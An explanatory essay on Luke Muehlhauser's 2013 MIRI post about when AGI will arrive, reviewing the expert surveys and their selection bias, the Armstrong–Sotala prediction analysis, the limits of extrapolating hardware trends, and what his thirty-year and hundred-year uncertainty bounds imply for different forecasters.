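# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay "When Will AI Be Created?"

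## What is the essay, and why was it written?

"When Will AI Be Created?" is an essay about forecasting that Luke Muehlhauser published in May 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He was its executive director at the time. The "AI" of the title is roughly what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, whether a single date or probabilities over many dates, is called an AI timeline. Several well-known writers had just offered such forecasts, and Muehlhauser answered that nobody had good enough evidence to be confident of any date.

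Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated aim in the early years was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and held the post until 2015. MIRI took its present name in January 2013. In April, a month before the essay, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research on Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals stay good for people. MIRI (2013) described its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact.

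That mission names no date, yet most decisions about how to pursue it depend on one. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, summarised the essay point by point for an online group that was reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and one of the points is that different time scales have different policy implications. It is easy to fill in what this meant for MIRI. Foundational mathematics is slow. If AGI were ten years away, a new programme of theorems would probably finish too late, and the money might do more good among the engineers already building the systems. If AGI were three centuries away, a donor could reasonably ask why anyone should pay for the work now. MIRI's plan made most sense for something in between. An early date would also have helped it raise money, so readers had some reason to discount whatever date its director named. Muehlhauser named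 none. (The refusal cost MIRI less than it may seem, since a wide spread of possible dates still includes early ones, and a fair chance of an early date is reason enough to start.)

### The press debate of May 2013

MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* was Muehlhauser's quick reply to recent predictions about strong AI, an older name for roughly the same thing as AGI. It opens by calling strong AI "the topic of the week" and listing the people who had made it so. Kevin Drum of the magazine Mother Jones expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040. Karl Smith of Forbes and "M.S." of The Economist seemed to agree, more or less. Moshe Vardi, then editor of the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, had also made a prediction. MIRI (2013) dates the essay to 15 May, only a day after other outlets had taken up Drum's article.

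Drum's reasoning is a clear example of the kind that Muehlhauser distrusted. In a passage reprinted in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), Drum measures computers as fractions of a human brain. They had gone from a trillionth of its power to a billionth, then a millionth, and now stood at a thousandth, about the level of a hamster. Getting from a trillionth to a thousandth took some thirty doublings, and reaching a whole brain would take only ten more. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often extend it to computing power in general, with a doubling time of eighteen months to two years. At that pace the last ten doublings would take fifteen to twenty years, so computers would match the brain's power some years before Drum's date of 2040.

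Drum used the same arithmetic to explain why AI looked so unimpressive in 2013. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), a Mother Jones summary of the article, Drum granted that driverless cars and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, seem like weak evidence that AGI is near. But Drum argued that we should expect weak-looking examples along the way, because steady doubling looks like nothing for a long time and then suddenly like a great deal. Doubling does work this way, but the argument is hard to test, because we should also expect unimpressive machines if AGI is two hundred years away. Drum also worried that automation would leave a large part of the world permanently unemployed within two or three decades while the very rich owned the robots. Drum didn't claim to have proved any of this and described the article as a provocation.

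Drum's argument is weakest in the step from hardware to intelligence. *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*, a reply in Quartz by someone who ran a research institute on the subject, pointed out that Drum's article had at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law and only one sentence on the difficulty of software. Computers had matched the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, the writer noted, but nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could find their own energy outside the lab and build homes together. Muehlhauser makes the same complaint about software in the essay.

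Several commentators landed near 2040, but their agreement hardly corroborates the date. *In the long run, we are telepathic androids* (Siegel, 2013) excerpts a post from The Economist's blog, probably the one Muehlhauser had in mind. The blogger calls Drum's argument a good recap of points others had already made and adds one that Drum had missed, that robots will be telepaths. The blogger was discussing what would follow from Drum's date, not making a separate forecast.

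Vardi's prediction is more plausibly independent, and it is also more modest. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Vardi writes that by 2045 machines should be capable of "much of the work that humans can do". That is less than all human work, and doing people's jobs is not obviously the same as being as smart as they are.

Outside the magazines, the disagreement was far wider. Grace writes in the summary that informed people's estimates can vary between a small number of decades and a thousand years. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the question with Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in 2009. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls knowing of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but thinking it was plausibly thousands of years away, with the "uncertainty" lying "in the exponent", meaning he was unsure whether the number of years had two digits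 or four. Aaronson now considers that answer a mistake. Still, a serious computer scientist could give it in 2009, and the agreement of a few columnists means little when informed estimates vary that much.

### What "AI" means in the title

Drum and Vardi seem to have given dates for different events. The essay is about the arrival of AI with general intelligence, as opposed to software of the kind people already used in 2013 to search the web or recognise speech. Researchers call such programs narrow AI. Each handles one sort of task, sometimes far better than any person, and is useless for the rest. Muehlhauser explained the contrast three months after the essay in a follow-up post, MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). The post describes general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to bring about chosen results in many different kinds of situation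 without using excessive resources. A related mark of general intelligence is transfer, the use in one field of what one has learned in another.

Muehlhauser illustrates the difference with an imaginary "Kludge AI", which a team makes by bolting together the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser admits that individual humans are also mediocre or worse at most things and well above average at only a few. The Kludge AI might also resemble humans in that more hardware would improve its performance on many tasks at once. But it would lack the ability to take on more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary settings. The distinction is reasonable, but an outside observer could not easily check it, especially as the team adds more parts.

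For that reason, the post describes four practical tests, in what Muehlhauser considers increasing order of difficulty. The easiest is a version of the Turing test, under the expected rules of the $100,000 Loebner Prize, in which a program must convince half the judges that it is human during a thirty-minute free conversation that includes sound and pictures. In the coffee test, a robot must enter an ordinary American house it has never seen and work out how to make coffee. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, also proposed a test in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes like other students and get its degree. The hardest is the employment test proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which a system passes if it could completely automate economically important jobs. Muehlhauser leaned towards Nilsson's test as a provisional definition.

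A forecast date depends heavily on which test the forecaster has in mind. Two people can both say 2040, one thinking of the coffee test and the other of the employment test, and disagree by decades about when AI will reach a given level of ability. Even the employment test can be read in different ways. Nilsson first required that AI programs perform the jobs, and later only that people be able to automate them, partly because many present jobs will have disappeared anyway. Years may pass between being able to automate a job and doing so. The test also requires someone to choose which jobs count. Muehlhauser suggested a fixed list with a vocational exam for each job, but conceded that this was a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

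The history of chess gave another reason to be cautious about forecasting AGI. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They acknowledged that some trick might produce excellent chess and teach us little about human thought, much as the wheel carries us along without resembling a leg, but they saw no sign of one. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, and AGI did not follow. A forecaster in the 1970s who shared Good's view could have predicted the date for chess exactly and still been badly wrong about AGI. Muehlhauser saw Google's driverless car as a similar case. An AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken such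 a car for proof of AGI, without foreseeing that its makers would map nearly every road in advance.

Some critics went further and objected that AGI is so ill-defined that nobody can say much about it. Muehlhauser replied that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without precise definitions of either. This is a fair answer for research, but it works less well for forecasting, because somebody must eventually decide whether the event has happened, and a forecaster who can move the threshold afterwards can never be proved wrong. He may have come to think so too. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2015) begins by asking what exactly one is trying to forecast, and he answers in terms of what machines can do rather than how they do it.

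### The 2012 chapter

Muehlhauser had already written about some of this in a longer 2012 chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. Springer published it in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses* six weeks before the essay appeared. The chapter defends three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, which is the only timeline among the three claims, and a loose one. The second is that if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. The third is that such an explosion could destroy everything we value if nobody controls it, or bring enormous benefits if somebody does.

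Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper is relevant to the essay mostly because of the assumptions they declined to make. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware progress determines the pace of software progress, or that a faster computer thinks faster in any useful sense. They also left open whether technology grows exponentially or along a curve that flattens out, and whether AI research was speeding up or slowing down. An argument like Drum's depends on these assumptions. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued instead from convergence. Eyes evolved many times, and markets arise in very different societies, because many separate paths lead to them. Human-level AI might be a similar outcome, given better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and the strong economic incentive to build it. They also listed things that could hold it back, including an end to Moore's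 law and the collapse of society.

An argument of this kind is more robust than Drum's because it doesn't depend on any single trend continuing. But it hardly helps with dates. If there are many ways to build AGI and nobody knows how long any of them will take, one may think that somebody will probably succeed this century and still have no reason to prefer 2040 to 2080. The chapter got about this far on the question of "when", and the essay continues from there.

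According to Grace's summary, the essay argues that the date of AGI matters for policy but is hard to predict. Surveys of experts are of little use, because they may over-represent optimists and because experts are bad at this type of prediction. Hardware trends are not enough to predict the date, since AGI also needs software, which advances unevenly. Various plausible events could also speed progress up or slow it down. One should therefore not be confident either that AGI will arrive within thirty years or that it will take more than a hundred, though known methods might help forecasters do better.

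## Why did it give expert predictions little weight?

Asking AI researchers is an obvious way to improve on magazine columnists' predictions, and several people had surveyed them by May 2013. Muehlhauser objected that these surveys included too many optimists and that experts may have no skill at forecasting AGI. The first objection is less serious because a more careful survey could deal with it. If the second is right, it makes little difference which experts one asks.

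### The surveys available in 2013

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace's summary of the essay, mentions "several surveys" without saying which ones Muehlhauser cited. Grace later helped AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, to collect every known survey, which provides a list of candidates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives their samples, questions and results. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, ran the earliest in 1972. The next was in 2005, when William Bainbridge surveyed contributors to a series of reports on emerging technology. Two surveys took place at the AI@50 and AGI-09 conferences, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran another at its own Winter Intelligence meeting. Klein surveyed acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast, and Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers one at a time. The years in the table are medians, meaning the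 answer of the middle respondent.

| Survey | People asked | What they had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists working in or near AI | A computing system with adult human intelligence | 2022, with answers spread fairly evenly over 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | The means to build a machine equivalent in function to the human brain | 2085 |
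| AI@50, 2006 | Academics at an AI conference, including several dozen students and postdocs | Computers that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 82% said more than 50 years away, or never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people of unknown background | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AI that passes the Turing test | 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
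| FHI Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on the impacts of AGI | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 interviewees, about half of them working on AGI | AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if conditions stay favourable | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2035, 90% by 2070 |

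These are small samples. The AGI-09 median is in effect one person's answer, the eleventh of 21. The questions also differ a good deal. Kruel's interviewees were asked when a machine would be good at four technical subjects. Such a machine might well arrive before one that can do everything, and their date for a 50% chance is the earliest among the three surveys that collected one. Some people take "passing the Turing test" to mean only holding an ordinary conversation. Most people at AI@50 thought human-level AI was at least half a century off, but it is hard to say how much of the contrast with AGI-09, held three years later, comes from the audience rather than the question.

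Robin Hanson, an economist, asked a different sort of question altogether. From 2012 Hanson informally asked about ten experts in narrow fields of AI how far their own field had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the whole distance to human ability. Nearly all whose field had not already got there said 10% or less. At 10% every twenty years the journey takes two centuries, and only one of the six who commented on acceleration saw any. Hanson's question keeps researchers close to what they know, namely the past of their own subject. But the extrapolation assumes a constant pace, and it also assumes that someone can sensibly measure the distance to human ability. (AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers in 2016 and, at a first look, did not get such long timelines.)

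### How large is the selection bias?

Selection bias arises when the people asked, or the predictions recorded, are not typical of the whole group. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains why we should expect it in AI predictions. A person's AI timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as a hopeful temperament or a view of how technology usually develops. People who are hopeful about AI for these other reasons are more likely to make it their career, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in AGI. AGI researchers will therefore give earlier dates than other AI researchers even if everyone is equally well informed, which makes opinions gathered at an AGI conference especially unrepresentative.

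AI Impacts measured the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers using a database of public predictions that MIRI had commissioned from two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group first removed duplicates, survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions, and repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, which cut the number of predictions from 95 to 65. It then interpreted each statement, as best it could, as naming a year from which AGI was more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the 13 by AGI researchers had a median of 2033 and the 16 by other AI researchers had a median of 2051. The medians are eighteen years apart, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that the gap ranges from about five years between the most optimistic members of each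 group to at least sixty between the least optimistic. Six futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers, and six other people had a median of 2101, though groups of six are too small to support firm conclusions.

Kruel's interviews allow a cleaner comparison, since everyone answered much the same question within about two years. The median was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers, so the overall figure of 2035 depends heavily on whom Kruel interviewed. These results do not independently confirm those from the MIRI data, which include many of the same interviews.

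A gap between groups does not necessarily show bias. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, points out that AGI researchers may know more because they are closest to the work. They may also suffer from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Grace considered whether the shape of the data could show which explanation was right. For example, the planning fallacy might shorten every AGI researcher's estimate by the same proportion, whereas selection would make AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of AI researchers in general. All the explanations fit the data about equally well, though Grace found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect.

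Predictions by the heads of AI companies today are ambiguous in the same way. The careers charity 80,000 Hours expects these leaders to be too optimistic, but its *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that they can see the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Public statements also have a selection problem. People like to say in public what they think others don't already believe, and someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts (2015) also found a flaw in how the original MIRI database recorded opinions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, but the database had an entry only for Kurzweil.

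To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared each survey with public statements by similar people. The median survey answer was later than comparable statements by 7 years for the AGI-09 respondents, 11 for Kruel's AI researchers and 23 for Bainbridge's experts. It was 2 years earlier for Kruel's AGI researchers, and the other three surveys fell within the expected range. AI Impacts put the typical difference at roughly a decade. The true difference may be larger, because someone who publicly says AGI will exist by 2060 may expect it by 2040, and the method records only 2060.

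The median prediction in the cleaned data put AGI thirty years away, and all six public predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. Yet when Michie asked 67 computer scientists in 1972, their median estimate was fifty years. Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism may partly reflect which of them talked to the public.

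Muehlhauser was thus probably right that the surveys leaned towards early dates. But a comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* argues that they are still useful, because the bias is probably no more than a few decades and its direction is known. If experts see a 10% chance of AGI by 2022, one can treat that figure as a probable upper bound. This argument is reasonable if selection explains most of the gap. But if AGI researchers give early dates because they understand the subject better, correcting for their optimism makes the forecast worse. A few decades is also a lot for an organisation like MIRI, whose plans depended on whether it had twenty years or sixty.

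### What makes experts reliable?

Muehlhauser's other argument would apply even to a perfect sample. Psychologists have found that whether an expert deserves trust depends more on the task than on the expert. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI applied this research to AI timelines in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They thank Muehlhauser for advice, so he presumably knew the work well.

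Their summary draws on work by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (not the Klein of the 2007 survey). Experts tend to do well when the thing they judge stays the same, when they agree about what they are looking at, and when similar problems recur. They also do better when they can split a problem into parts, analyse it objectively and use decision aids. Above all, they need feedback, preferably immediate. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few thousand such forecasts has a good idea of what 70% means. A researcher who predicts AGI for 2040 may wait decades to learn the outcome of that single forecast.

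AGI prediction does badly on nearly all the criteria for reliable expert judgement. AGI would be a unique event, nobody had built anything like it, and researchers did not agree on what it was. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect some errors. They thought experts could make better predictions by breaking the problem into parts, building an explicit model or making interim predictions that events would soon test. Some forecasters had done this, but a surprising number relied on little more than a feeling.

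Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Even for video games, which need plenty of creative work, predicted release dates are usually too optimistic but not absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predicted when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, although they could state exactly what needed proving. Nobody in 2012 could say what new ideas AGI needed, if it needed any. Forecasters who treat AGI as grind therefore have to show that it needs no new ideas, and many did not.

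The argument's weakness is that it gives no quantities. Grace observed that a list of unfavourable conditions does not show whether to expect errors of ten years or two hundred. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that experts can predict some things well. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict how a reaction will turn out. AGI timelines are surely harder to predict, but AI Impacts had not investigated how much harder.

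A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that someone with a background in forecasting might make better predictions than AI experts, since skill at baking cakes does not make anyone good at predicting the future of the cake industry. Another replied that nobody seemed to be good at forecasting this sort of thing, and that a forecaster who didn't understand AI would be at a serious disadvantage.

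### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala then looked for signs of poor forecasting in past predictions. They used the original version of the MIRI database, which contained 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which said when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one, and the median member's prediction for a group of experts. If someone predicted only when partial or superhuman AI would arrive, he used that date without adjusting it.

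Some statements were open to interpretation. "Within thirty years" might mean a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away, or it might mean roughly thirty years. AI Impacts later pointed out that taking the midpoint could place the predictions "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people who say these probably mean much the same thing.

The predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven of the dates were after 2100. Since AGI can arrive only once, most of the forecasters must be wrong by decades.

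Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AGI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 18% would have fallen in that range by chance. AI Impacts tested the idea by comparing forecasters of different ages. If people aimed for the end of their lives, older forecasters should predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but in the cleaned data the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

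The other popular explanation is that forecasters always put AGI about twenty years away, which is near enough to make their work look important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala did find some evidence of this pattern. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AGI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

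The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. This group therefore leaves out every old forecast with a long horizon. The clustering also doesn't prove that people chose dates to suit themselves. AI Impacts accepted that there was weak evidence that people preferred dates around twenty years ahead, but little evidence that a bias caused this.

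### The mistake about experts

The paper's most damaging claim, which rested on a spreadsheet mistake, was that experts and non-experts made practically the same predictions. If years of work on AI make no difference to a forecast, there is little reason to ask AI researchers rather than anyone else. AI Impacts noticed the mistake because the published data had no column identifying the experts.

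A column called "expert authority" marked 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as expert. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. It apparently covered experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who offered an argument or a model went into the other group. Kurzweil, I. J. Good, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI, counted as a non-expert, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

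AI Impacts thought about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another thirty were doubtful for other reasons, which is enough to make the comparison worthless as evidence about experts. Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' four groups, and this time the groups' predictions differed. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% for AGI researchers. Armstrong noted that the data were very sparse.

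Most of the paper's other findings don't depend on the faulty column. The forecasters still disagree by decades, and the test of the Maes-Garreau law never used the distinction between experts and non-experts. The predictions also still cluster, with 34 of all 95 (36%) falling between 16 and 25 years ahead. But the correction doesn't show that experts forecast well. Their predictions could differ from other people's because they know more or because they are more hopeful, a problem that selection bias already raised.

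### Does disagreement make the average useless?

Wide disagreement among experts shows that many individual predictions are inaccurate, but AI Impacts replied that the whole distribution may still be informative, even if individual experts are wrong by decades. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and most are badly wrong. If about as many guess too high as too low, the middle guess can be close to the truth.

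This works only when people make different mistakes. If nearly everyone asked is an optimist, the middle answer will be optimistic too, however many people are asked. Experts may also copy one another. The surveys that asked for probabilities agreed rather well, mostly placing a 50% chance of AGI between 2040 and 2050, and the poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) fits the same pattern. In *A summary of AI surveys*, Grace (2015) thought this agreement was probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. The agreement was also some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different results would have shown that the surveys were unreliable.

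Hanson's results are a more serious problem than the disagreement between individuals, because they suggest that the form of the question can change the answer by more than a century, which averaging the responses doesn't correct.

Even so, Grace argued that predictions would have to be very inaccurate and biased before they were worth ignoring, especially when there was so little else to go on: "The bar for ridicule is well before the bar for being uninformative." Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later gave this some support. It compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and found that, on the broadest summary, the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". In 2015, AI Impacts guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative, which is a milder verdict than Muehlhauser's.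 On this view, the surveys of 2013 were good enough evidence to treat AGI by the 2040s as a serious possibility, but much too weak to rule out a date after 2100.

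## Why did it reject trend extrapolation, and how much uncertainty did it recommend?

According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Muehlhauser objected to trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending a measured curve into the future, because AGI needs software as well as hardware, and software seemed to be a large part of what was holding it up. The obvious curve to extend is computing power per dollar, which had risen for decades by 2013. Extending it seems to avoid the problems with relying on experts, since it doesn't require anyone's opinion about AGI.

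### Why a hardware trend doesn't give a date

Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much computing power AGI needs. Drum assumed that it needs as much as a human brain. But the amount depends on the software. An efficient program might need much less than a brain and an inefficient one much more, and without a suitable program no amount of hardware is enough. Suppose computing power per dollar reliably doubles every two years, and a forecaster's lowest and highest estimates of what AGI needs differ by a factor of a million. A million is about twenty doublings, so the date is still uncertain by about forty years.

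Muehlhauser thought it would be difficult to extrapolate software progress instead, because software often improves less smoothly than hardware and good measures of it are hard to design. If a chess program plays better than it did five years ago, some of the improvement may come from a faster computer. Grace suggested running different versions of a program on the same test problems to find out how much software and hardware had each contributed. Even then, the result would only measure progress at chess, which had already turned out to be a poor indicator of progress toward AGI.

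Researchers can now measure some of this. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. Chip performance for the same money has improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of roughly three to seven presumably comes in large part from better software, although competition between sellers can also lower prices.

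Progress is still uneven, however. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, includes an index of what the best models can do in its *Trends in AI* charts. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year on this index. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score began to rise by 14 points a year. Someone who had extended the earlier trend in summer 2024 would have expected less than half of the progress that followed. No one knows what score on such an index would amount to AGI, either.

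### What could break the trends

Muehlhauser also named events that could make progress much slower or faster than any trend would suggest. Progress would slow if Moore's law ended, easy discoveries became scarce, society collapsed or people lost interest in building AGI. Breakthroughs in neuroscience, enhanced human abilities and more funding would speed it up. Later in 2013, on the discussion forum LessWrong, a systems engineer who expected AGI around 2025 objected to each of the four obstacles, and Muehlhauser answered some of the objections.

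The worry about Moore's law followed an earlier slowdown in clock speeds. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) explains that smaller transistors used to switch faster and run at lower voltages, so processor clock speeds doubled about every two years while power consumption stayed roughly constant. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down, and clock speeds levelled off from 2005. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a twentieth of a program has to run one step at a time, adding processors can never make it more than twenty times faster. Muehlhauser also cited a paper on "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off because the chip cannot safely power all its transistors at once.

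The engineer agreed that parallel software is harder to write but thought that companies such as Google had mostly solved the problem with tools they kept to themselves. When Muehlhauser asked about dark silicon, the engineer replied that the paper left out three-dimensional chips and designs that spread the work over many small chips. The engineer added that papers announcing a hard limit to Moore's law were common and in practice prompted somebody to design around the limit.

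So far the engineer has been right about this, at least for the chips that matter most to AI. According to Epoch AI, the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, within the range of eighteen months to two years that people like Drum assumed in 2013. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. These performance figures are peaks from specification sheets, and real programs get less out of a chip. But the difficulty of writing parallel software has hurt AI less than many other uses of computers, because training a large model is mostly multiplications that can run at the same time.

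Even in hardware, improvement has not been smooth. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster looking at the first eighteen months could have concluded that Moore's law was over. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one recent year the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times.

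The shortage of easy discoveries, or "low-hanging fruit", is harder to check. The idea is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later step takes more work. The engineer replied that better hardware makes hard discoveries easier. Chess, for example, was a hard research problem in the 1980s but would have been an easy one by 2013. This is a good answer where computing power was the main obstacle, as it was in chess, but not where researchers lack an idea. Carl Shulman, a researcher who was debating AI timelines with Yudkowsky at about this time, had looked at software progress in games, speech, vision and navigation, and found that big innovations were not arriving much faster than they used to. Computers had become vastly more powerful in the meantime, so perhaps the remaining discoveries were getting harder about as quickly as better hardware was helping researchers make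 them.

The engineer argued that only a total, worldwide collapse of society would make much difference, because a lone programmer could carry on through anything less and governments might even spend more on AI for defence and surveillance. This assumes that a lone programmer could build AGI. If AGI needs enormous data centres, a much milder crisis could delay it by cutting off the money or the supply of chips. Muehlhauser wrote that the only thing that had ever changed his own timeline was learning how bad the 2008 financial crisis had been and how little leaders had done about its causes. He now expected less economic growth, and so a somewhat later date for AGI.

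Disinclination means that people lose the desire or incentive to build AGI. The engineer asked for one case of an industry that knew a revolutionary change was coming soon and ignored it because existing products were good enough. Muehlhauser didn't offer one. But people may also hold back because a technology frightens them or a government forbids it, and the engineer's challenge doesn't address those cases.

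The events that might speed up AI development got less discussion, and the engineer simply called them reasonable. Neuroscience could help by showing how the brain does what programmers cannot yet make a computer do. Human enhancement could produce better researchers, but probably not soon. Shulman supposed that scientists would develop the necessary genetic engineering within ten to twenty years, that parents would use it widely ten years later, and that the children would do their best work twenty years after that. Even on this fast schedule, enhanced researchers would not reach their prime before the 2050s.

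Funding has turned out to matter a great deal. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers spent just under $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose about sixteenfold in less than three years, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. Anyone who projected AI's computing power from Moore's law alone would have got the price of chips about right but badly underestimated how many chips people would buy. This supports Muehlhauser's doubts about hardware trends, though he put more emphasis on the danger that Moore's law would end.

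### The thirty-year and hundred-year limits

Muehlhauser's limits, counted from 2013, mean that one should not be confident either that AGI will arrive before 2043 or that it will arrive only after 2113. How much this rules out depends on what "confident" means. In the example that follows, it means at least 70% sure.

This calculation also assumes that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year after 2013. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is then one half to the power t/m, where m is the number of years from 2013 to the forecaster's median year. In the exchange with the engineer, Muehlhauser put his own median at about 2065, provided that science does not come to a general halt, so m is 52. That gives a 33% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 (one minus one half to the power 30/52) and a 26% chance that it arrives only after 2113 (one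 half to the power 100/52).

Yudkowsky put his own median that year at around 2035 and Shulman's at around 2080. The table adds two more extreme forecasts, from the engineer and from Hanson. Hanson's questions to researchers suggested that human-level ability was about two centuries away. The calculation treats each date as a median, though neither of them necessarily meant it as one.

| Forecaster | Median year | Chance per year | AGI by 2043 | AGI after 2113 | Within both limits? |
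|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 2025 | 5.6% | 82% | under 1% | No |
| Yudkowsky | 2035 | 3.1% | 61% | 4% | Yes |
| Muehlhauser | 2065 | 1.3% | 33% | 26% | Yes |
| Shulman | 2080 | 1.0% | 27% | 36% | Yes |
| Hanson's extrapolation | 2213 | 0.3% | 10% | 71% | No |

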